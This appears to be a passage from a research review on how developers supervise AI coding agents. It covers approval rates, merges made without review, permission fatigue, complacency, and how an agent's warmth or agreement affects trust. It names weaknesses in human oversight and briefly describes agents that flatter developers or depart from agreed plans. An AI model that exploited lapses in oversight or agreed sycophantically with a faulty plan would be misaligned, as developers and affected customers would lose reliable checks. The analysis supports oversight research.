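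Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, describe the rise in approval as replicated, but they analysed the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so their result is not independent confirmation. They add that the rise was gradual, since a straight line fitted it better than a series of sudden steps. They also report no clear trend in approval of human work, whereas the first paper reported a decline. This makes the 10-point lead for agents in June look less secure.

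They mainly asked whether reviewers' comments became emptier with experience. They scored 10,104 inline comments on vocabulary variety, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or called for action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments but of much the same kind, as one would expect if the code contained fewer problems. However, someone who skims a change could also write a good comment about the one problem they notice, so this does not rule out habituation.

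The researchers did detect a change when they used software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce, though reviewers changed in different ways. Yu, Liu and Zhang treat tracking this change as a possible way to monitor habituation. But a reviewer's comments will also change when the code under review changes, for example from the login page in March to the payment system in June, however carefully they read both.

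### Changes merged without review

Yu and colleagues' data cover only people who left a review, so they omit anyone who merged agent code without leaving one. Estimates of how often that happens vary widely.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review, all projects in the curated collection | 61% | not measured |
| No recorded review, projects with both kinds | 29% | 35% |
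| No recorded human participation, projects with both kinds | 70% | 69% |
| Merged without human review, mid-2025 | over 50% | about 14% |
| Merged without human review, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |

The first three rows come from Duma and colleagues. The 61% mostly reflects which projects use agents heavily. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people were about equally likely to take part in reviewing either kind. However, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues also point out that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving any record of having read it.

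The last two rows come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the history of 2,860 projects that used agents. By early 2026, the projects merged agent work without human review about as rarely as they did human work. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours, still well below the eight hours for human work.

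Agarwal and colleagues say that this trend runs opposite to the one Yu and colleagues found, but the two are compatible. Most of the decline in unreviewed merges came after Yu and colleagues' data end. The decline also concerns whether anyone reviews a change at all, while Yu and colleagues' trend concerns what experienced reviewers decide. A project could start requiring reviews in the same month that its regular reviewers become more lenient.

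In the average project, the pull request's listed author was the only human in the discussion for 40% of agent pull requests and 22% of human ones. For agent work, that person is usually the developer who gave the agent the task. They count as an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the code's author, but if it is considered a tool, they are reviewing their own work with no one else checking it.

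Studies disagree about how much discussion agent pull requests receive. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50% of agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly more comments on agent work, but the difference was negligible. Differences in how studies treat automated reviewers could explain such disagreements. In Duma and colleagues' mixed projects, AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agent work and 56% of those on human work.

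### Approving what an agent does

Companies that make coding agents can also see decisions that never reach a pull request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

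Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more because they are watching it closely, but interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned approval off can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise as people turned approval off even if they objected to no more actions than before. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using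 it long before their 750th session, so the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who stays as much as how people change.

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had reason to stress how little attention people paid to them.

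Either careful or careless users could produce the 97% approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%, and so might a user who approved at random and let nearly every harmful one through. To distinguish careful from careless approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

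The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. The testers also judged a single command rather than a diff. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that most of the 97% were considered decisions. It is also consistent with what careful code reviewers admitted to Wu and colleagues, that they often approved actions with little scrutiny.

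Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automated check by default. Later figures on automatic approval will therefore be weaker evidence of users' choices.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of trust

The share of agent work that people accept depends heavily on the project. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Some came from developers who submitted agent-written work under their own names, with traces of the agent only in the commit records. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests and 78.9% of the human-written ones. Within the same projects, though, the agent-written ones were merged 4 percentage points less often.

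Both results can be true if agents do more of their work in lenient projects than people do. Suppose one project merges 95% of human changes and 91% of agent changes, and a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If 80% of agent changes but only half of human changes go to the lenient project, the overall merge rates are 84% for agents and 77.5% for people, even though each project merges a higher share of human changes.

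Projects merged pull requests that openly came from an agent 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones for the same type of change. Distrust of the label might explain this, but so might selection, since a developer who submits an agent's work under their own name has probably checked it first and discarded the worst.

Rejection is just as hard to interpret. Common causes include reviewers abandoning a pull request and changes duplicating other work, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) that only 36% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

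Developers also accept agents' work when they intend to check it later. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about the plans that agents write before coding. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line, so a record of approved plans would make this person look more trusting than they were.

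The approval rate per review also depends on how many rounds of comments a change needs. If a reviewer comments twice on a change and then approves it, one of the three reviews is an approval. If the next change needs only one round of comments, the share is one in two. The rate rises even though the reviewer accepted both changes.

### The missing record for copied code

Code copied from forums leaves no comparable record of what developers accept or reject. Researchers who trace forum answers into GitHub projects or Android apps find only the snippets that developers kept. They cannot calculate an acceptance rate because they cannot see the snippets that developers read and rejected, or pasted, tried and deleted. A website could count how often visitors copy a snippet, but that would not show what happened to it afterwards.

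Human pull requests do not fill the gap, because reviewers usually cannot tell which lines, if any, came from a forum.

A fair comparison would need records from the developer's editor that cover similar tasks. The records would have to show which forum snippets and agent changes the developer saw, how long the developer spent checking each one, and whether the code was still there a month later. Researchers would also have to test the code, including any the developer rejected.

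## Why checking declines

Reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience with it, but the records do not establish why. Researchers have long studied a similar question in people who supervise autopilots and other machines. In a 1997 review of this work, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that overreliance, which they called misuse, depends on the person's workload, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how noticeable its state is. They also found that disuse, the neglect of a machine that could help, commonly follows false alarms.

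Even an accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a security scanner flags 90% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, and one change in 100 is unsafe. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so roughly five warnings in six are false. A developer who learns to dismiss the warnings ends up relying more on the agent. Permission requests probably have the same effect, because most of the commands that agents try to run are harmless.

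### Busy people and steady machines

In this research, complacency means watching a machine too little because one assumes it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment, in which 40 people operated a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants the system's detection rate stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. When people only had to monitor, they noticed nearly every malfunction.

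Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, report that one version of the constant system was right 87.5% of the time and another only 56.25%, and that people relied too much on both. Steady performance may therefore make people complacent even when it is poor. Competition for attention seems to matter too, since Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

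Developers often work under these conditions, since they can do something else while the agent edits files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect that these developers didn't need to watch because they gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' larger survey, however, most respondents said they did watch.

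The 20-minute figure tells us little about code review, because a pilot who looks away may miss a failure altogether, while a diff stays on the screen until the developer deals with it. Permission requests are closer to cockpit monitoring, because they interrupt other work and repeat. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after 50 or more requests than early on. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had been asked to confirm things so often that they no longer talked the plan through and just answered "yes, yes, yes". The evidence of complacency in reviewing code itself is weaker, since the fall in comments that Yu and colleagues found could also reflect better code.

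### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's answer instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Dzindolet and colleagues studied it by showing students about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. After each photograph, a program indicated whether it had detected a soldier, and then the student decided whether one was there. The students knew the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

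Students were wrong 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that misuse (relying on the program too much) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little). However, if those rates held for the group whose program was right 90% of the time, its members were wrong on about 14% of the photographs, compared with 10% if they had accepted every verdict. That would mean they relied on the program too little, even though its mistakes influenced them.

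In related experiments, the students gave their own answers before they saw the program's, then chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the program had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people rely on a machine when its answer comes first and neglect it when they have already made up their minds. They call this evidence indirect, and the tasks also differed, since students judged photographs with a hint in one procedure and bet on themselves or the machine in the other. Some students said that it was fairer to be paid for their own work.

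Later researchers named two opposite tendencies. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", people's tendency to give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

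People may expect a lot from a machine before they use it, then lose faith once they see it fail. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to predict how many errors a program and another student would make on 200 photographs. They expected about 14 from the program and 46 from the student. People also often overrate their own performance compared with the machine's, and the researchers found that regular feedback showing the program did better reduced disuse of it.

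Some developers' comments about unfamiliar code fit the idea that people compare the agent's ability with their own. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another usually trusted the model about libraries they had never used. The same developers might overrule an agent in a language they know well.

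None of this gives developers an obvious reason to favour agents over forums. A forum answer also arrives before the developer has written anything, and Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to rely on a human adviser's answer in the same way. Someone who does not know Go has as much reason to defer to a stranger on Stack Overflow as to an agent. The students' predictions favoured machines over people, but the label experiments with code found no such preference. Experience may explain the difference, since the students had not yet used the program, while two thirds of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey complained of AI solutions that were almost right.

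### When a check is worth the time

Checking can also decline without any lapse of attention or mistaken belief, simply because it takes time. A developer gains by checking a change when

fault probability × chance of catching the fault × loss from the fault > cost of the check.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, a check takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of faults, and each fault that gets through takes up ten hours of the developer's time. On average, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.30 hours and takes 0.25 hours, so it is worth doing. In 100 checked changes, there are on average five faults, and two get through.

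Then the agent improves, and only 3% of its changes are faulty. A check now saves 0.18 hours on average but still takes 0.25, so a sensible developer stops checking, and all three faults in every 100 changes get through.

| Per 100 changes | 5% faulty, checked | 3% faulty, not checked | 3% faulty, still checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that get through | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hours spent checking | 25 | 0 | 25 |
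| Hours lost to faults | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Total hours | 45 | 30 | 37 |

More faults get through with the better agent, but the developer is 15 hours better off. Checking stops being worthwhile when the fault rate drops below about 4.2%. Once the developer stops checking, the fault rate would have to fall below 2% before fewer faults got through than at 5% with checking.

Skipping a check may make sense for the developer and still be bad for other people. If the unsafe balance lookup exposes customers' accounts, the customers and the company bear much of the loss. Suppose each fault takes up another ten hours of their time. At a 3% fault rate, a check then saves 0.36 hours in total and is worth doing, although the developer still gains by skipping it.

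The developer also has to know the fault rate, and hidden faults make it look lower than it is. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, but three of every five faults resemble the unsafe lookup and never show up in normal use. A developer who counts only visible faults will estimate the rate at 2%, stop checking, and let through all five faults in every hundred changes.

Changes also differ in how much harm they can do. If a fault in a login page would take 40 hours to deal with, a check saves an average of 0.72 hours even at a 3% fault rate, so a developer who skips most checks should still do that one. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described adjusting their checks to the possible harm. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Another read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked.

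### Whether people respond to the cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of account on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

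In the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route made no difference. In the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The result for medium mazes was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Explanations thus helped when they saved people a lot of work.

When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), which were hard to use, people accepted more wrong answers than when the route was highlighted, and about as many as when they got no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In a separate experiment with 114 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

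The explanations in these experiments always contained visible evidence of any error, but an agent's often do not. The two passing tests of the balance lookup are quick to read, but they look the same whether or not the query is safe. A test that enters `tom' or '1'='1` and confirms that the database returns nothing would be more like the blue line. If such evidence cut a check from 15 minutes to three without changing how many faults it caught, checking would be worthwhile at any fault rate above about 0.8%. At 3%, the developer would start checking again and let through 1.2 faults per 100 changes instead of three.

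Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and reward of checking, but did not test how people respond to changes in the AI's accuracy. Other experiments that did so had mixed results. Students relied on the soldier-spotting program about equally whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time, and the flight-simulator participants became complacent with a poor system as well as a good one. But Dzindolet and colleagues cite two other studies in which people relied more on more reliable automation. There is good evidence that people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding, but less evidence that they reduce their checking as the machine becomes more accurate.

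### How long it takes to check code

Checking takes up a large part of the time people spend programming with AI. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers at a large company did short tasks with the GitHub Copilot of August 2022, then watched recordings of themselves and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Including time spent editing suggestions, the total was 34.3%.

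Much of the checking happened after programmers had accepted the code. They put off thinking about a suggestion 61 times, often because they wanted to see it with syntax colouring or see where the next lines led. They accepted nearly all of these suggestions and verified 53% of them immediately afterwards, though they may never have checked some of the others. Counting this later work raised the average time spent verifying such a suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers also later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before thinking them through, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

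The suggestions that programmers verified before accepting averaged 69 characters and took about 7 seconds to check, including any second look. At that pace, checking a 200-line change with 40 characters per line would take nearly 14 minutes. This estimate is only a rough guide to checking an agent's work, because the programmers were checking short pieces of code that they were in the middle of writing. In a change across several files, a reviewer must also work out how the pieces fit together.

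The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed explained why agents' code takes so long to review. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another wanted to change something as small as a font size and first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Corrections add to the work because an agent that fixes one problem may also change other things, and the developer then has to review everything again.

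Some of the developers replaced reading the code with easier checks, such as looking at test results, skimming the agent's summary, or judging the work by the plan they had agreed with the agent beforehand. One practitioner in Felder and colleagues' study barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. That saves time only if the agent follows the plan, and Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans. Another developer ran the same prompt through two agents and had more confidence when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is right, but it is weaker evidence than it appears if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

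These substitutes reduce the effort of checking and may also reduce the chance of catching a fault. Looking at the test results for the balance lookup takes a minute, but it cannot expose the injection fault. A developer who counts it as a security check will think they are still reviewing the agent's work, although they have stopped checking for this fault.

### Code that already fits

The time that checking takes may create a trust gap even in a developer who thinks forum code and agents' code are equally reliable. The developer has to read at least some of a forum snippet to adapt it. An agent's change already fits the project, so the developer can use it without reading any of it, and all the time spent on review is extra.

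Suppose that carefully reading a four-line snippet takes three minutes, but the developer has to spend two of them anyway to rename the table and variables. With the same illustrative figures for loss and catch rate, the extra minute of checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.3% of snippets are faulty. For the agent's change, which takes 15 minutes to review, the threshold is 4.2%. A developer who believes that 3% of snippets and 3% of agent changes are faulty would therefore check the snippet and approve the agent's change unread, without trusting the agent more.

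Most of that difference comes from the size of the agent's change. If the agent had proposed only those four lines, reviewing them would take three minutes, all of it extra, and the threshold would be about 0.8%. In this example, fit alone nearly triples the threshold, and size then multiplies it by five. A developer could narrow the gap by asking the agent for smaller changes, as many of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees did.

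The example may be too generous in assuming that a developer who adapts code is partway to checking it. Brandt and colleagues watched a student change names and values in code he did not fully understand. A developer who renames `user_data` looks at the unsafe query, but will notice the fault only if they know what SQL injection looks like. Adapting code also introduces mistakes, which an agent that has read the project can avoid. Some of the reading that developers no longer do was needed only to prevent those mistakes.

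In Mozannar and colleagues' study, 14 of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot helped them stay focused and spend less time searching. One said that the code "just appeared inline", so they didn't have to go through several Stack Overflow links. Only six participants were concerned about the quality of their code.

None of these studies isolates the effect of how well code fits the project, because agents' code and forum code also differ in length, source and quality. To measure that effect, researchers could give two groups of developers the same unsafe lookup from the same stated source. One group would get it already in place with the project's own names, and the other would have to paste it in and adapt it. If both groups rated the source equally but fewer people in the first group noticed the fault, the difference would be due to fit rather than trust in AI.

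## Whether humanlike and confident agents are trusted more

A coding agent can call itself "I", praise the developer's plan and explain its code in fluent prose. Checking the code takes time, so developers might trust it partly because of how the agent presents it.

Researchers often study such features as part of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something nonhuman. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) uses the word more narrowly, to mean attributing a humanlike mind that can think and feel. Anthropomorphism in this sense is a belief, and designers can influence it only through how a machine behaves, looks or sounds.

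An agent can have a name and a voice, speak in the first person, be warm or agreeable, and explain things confidently and fluently. These four features are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others. A textbook, for example, can explain things confidently without seeming humanlike.

### A name and a voice

Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female identity and a recorded human voice. The voice described the car's features and what was about to happen, using much the same script as the experimenter used with the group in the unnamed self-driving car. During the second drive, another vehicle hit the participant's car in a nearly unavoidable crash.

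On a combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.02). Their reactions to the crash differed most clearly, which the researchers judged from heart rate and how startled people looked on video. Their answers to eight questions about trust did not differ significantly between the two cars (p = 0.14), so a voice may calm people without changing what they think of the car's driving.

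Iris may also have seemed more capable because the car itself announced what was coming. The researchers measured anthropomorphism by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone who gives high ratings may just think the car drives well.

A much larger experiment with chatbots found that humanlike design had no overall effect on trust. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, used informal language, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

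People rated the first version about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale. In a game with real rewards, they then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants did not rate the humanlike version as more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not trust it more. Some humanlike designs raised stated trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, but these national differences are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country.

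*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI that supports decisions. Adding humanlike cues made the AI seem more human but did not directly change trust. People who saw it as more humanlike trusted it more, but this could be because people who already trust an AI are more likely to see it as humanlike.

### Trust after a mistake

People might keep more of their trust in a machine that gives bad advice if it seems humanlike. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues report three experiments in which trust in more humanlike advisers held up better as their advice got worse. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate this with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from always right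 to always wrong. The decline in trust differed between advisers, but there was little evidence that any of them kept people's trust.

Other results are just as mixed. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, a chatbot that behaved like a friend gained more trust than a formal, servant-like one and lost less of it after failures. But in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, an experiment with about 50 people, average trust in an industrial robot fell from 85 points to 64 after a failure, and describing the robot in human terms made no significant difference.

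A developer whose agent is usually right has good reason to keep trusting it after one error. In the word task, though, someone who still trusted an adviser when all its advice was wrong would have been trusting it too much.

### "I'm not sure"

First-person speech can convey doubt as well as friendliness. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group got no help from AI, and three groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one of these three groups, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so the phrases gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

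| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt, because only the first-person group agreed with the AI significantly less, and was right significantly more often, than the group that saw no doubt. But the two groups that saw doubt did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system than people in either of the other groups, which is better evidence that the word "I" matters. They did not find the system any more or less humanlike.

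Each question had only two possible answers, so the published accuracy figures also show how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, which suggests what effect the two kinds of phrase had.

| | Accepted wrong answers stated without doubt | Accepted wrong answers stated with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 67% | does not apply |
| First-person doubt | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal doubt | 67% | 52% |

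Impersonal doubt seems to have made people wary only of the answers that expressed it, while first-person doubt seems to have made them warier of the system's other answers too. Participants' explanations fit this interpretation, since 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. But Kim and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the pattern could be chance. Doubt also reduced acceptance of right answers, from 95% to 83% in the impersonal group but only from 92% to 89% in the first-person group.

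The confidence a phrase expresses probably affects reliance more than whether it contains "I". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's", although both phrases are in the first person. They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which doesn't indicate certainty or doubt.

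### Warmth and agreement

Competence raises trust in a chatbot much more than warmth does, although warmth makes the chatbot seem more human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 58 people, mostly of student age, talk to a chatbot instructed to show different levels of warmth and competence. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth raised trust by 0.6 points and ratings of humanlikeness by 1.3, while competence had no significant effect on humanlikeness ratings. The extra trust in the more competent version may have been justified if its answers really were better.

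In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) changed the tone of a chatbot's answers but not the facts. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with the chatbot's answer, and three of the answers were wrong. The warm version began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words.

Warmth seems to have made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, but even this is uncertain because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077). The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, because when the chatbot was wrong, the estimated odds of agreement were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (p = 0.03). But when the chatbot was right, the odds were also 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. That depended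 mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited other websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

In the follow-up experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and showed them experts' advice to set aside money for the barrier's risks. An assistant then argued against the experts. Judging by changes in people's confidence, the assistant was less persuasive when it was warm rather than neutral, or when it tailored its explanations to people's background, although combining the two partly reversed this. Neither detectably changed people's decisions.

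There is stronger evidence that people trust a model more when it agrees with them than when it is warm to them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people had more confidence in both the ability and the integrity of a model that validated them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which already tended to flatter and agree, with a more objective version. In discussions of opinions, people rated their trust in the ordinary chatbot at an average of 4.3 out of 5, and in the objective version at 3.7.

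People may object to flattery when they notice it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found lower trust in chatbots that seemed obsequious and higher trust in those that seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are correlations, so they do not show that excitement itself increased trust.

An agent's agreement could be risky in programming because the developer's plan may be faulty. If the developer suggests building the balance lookup by joining pieces of text, an agreeable agent might praise the idea and write the unsafe query. The developer would then trust the agent more because it agreed, even though agreeing made its code worse. The title of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) indicates that a friendlier model may also deserve less trust.

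### The human wrote the forum post

If developers trusted code because its source seemed human, they should trust forum code more than an agent's. A person usually wrote the forum answer, in the first person and under a name that readers can look up, while an agent can only imitate this. The label experiments do not support the humanlikeness explanation either, because reviewers did not prefer code that they thought an AI had written.

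An agent may behave more like a colleague than a page of old forum answers does, but that does not explain why developers would trust its code more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its understanding of their point of view and 23% the speed of its responses, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. By these standards, an agent that discusses the developer's own project could seem more human than a stranger's forum answer from 2014. But in the same researchers' other experiment, the more humanlike chatbot gained no extra trust.

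There do not seem to be any experiments in which developers receive the same code from assistants that differ only in style. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund surveyed groups of 29 and 11 developers about how personality affects their view of these tools, a related question, in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Evidence on the effect of style itself has to come from other tasks.

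### Reasons, replies and requests

Unlike a forum post, an agent writes code at the developer's request, explains that particular change, and answers questions. These differences have little to do with whether the agent seems human.

The flood-barrier experiment gives some evidence that explanations increase trust. In all four versions, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, so the assistant's arguments may have mattered more than its tone. But everyone talked to an assistant, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway. The assistant also always spoke after the experts, and that order may have affected the result. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which wrong explanations from ChatGPT made people less accurate. Forum answers often include explanations too, so explanations can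 make developers trust an agent more than a forum only if the agent's are more convincing, perhaps because they refer to the developer's own files.

People may trust an agent more because it can reply to them. According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people consider information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and are worse at spotting its errors. But people can rely on a chatbot without talking to it. In the experiment with six factual questions, participants most commonly sent the chatbot no messages, yet many still accepted its wrong answers. Having a ready-made answer may matter more than being able to discuss it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people reported basing their answer on their own web search for 93% of questions when they had no AI, but for 19% when the AI answered without expressing doubt.

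The effect of having asked for the code is the least tested of the three. A developer who wrote the request may see the result as partly their own work and judge it more kindly, as Dzindolet and colleagues' students did when they bet on their own answers. But many agent users surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues worried about code they no longer saw as theirs. Developers also ask for something when they search a forum, so an experiment would have to separate making a request from receiving code that fits it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) separately varied whether a chatbot praised people and whether it adapted its opinions to theirs. Researchers could use the same design to vary who made the request and whether the developer could ask questions, while keeping the code and its explanation the same.

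So far, the evidence that signs of competence raise trust is stronger than the evidence for any of these. Signs of competence had by far the larger effect in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, and an agent gives such a sign whenever it reports that its tests passed. Similarly, *Vibe coding* (2025) examined videos of people who program mainly by talking to an AI, and found that their trust grew as the code kept working. In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), greater trust made people more willing to build software with the AI. Neither study compared different styles of assistant, so neither shows how much a pleasant manner contributed.

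Wu and colleagues found that developers accepted AI suggestions more readily when a task was either very familiar or very unfamiliar. For tasks in between, they wanted outside evidence, such as other programmers' experience, which a friendlier or more confident assistant would not have given them.

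## Whether agents should lower trust in their own code

A report that all tests passed can make a developer more confident in an agent's code, including the parts that no test covered. Designers could have the agent lower trust in everything it writes, for example by ending every summary with a warning that AI makes mistakes. Or they could have it say more about risky changes and less about the rest, so that developers trust riskier changes less.

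The two proposals can have very different results. Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of changes to date formats and to the login page, and 99% of the date format changes are safe but only 80% of the login page changes are. A developer expects 95% of each kind to be safe. A warning that lowers both expectations to 90% brings the developer close to the true average of 89.5%. But the developer is now 9 points too suspicious of the date format changes, up from 4, and still 10 points too trusting of the login page changes.

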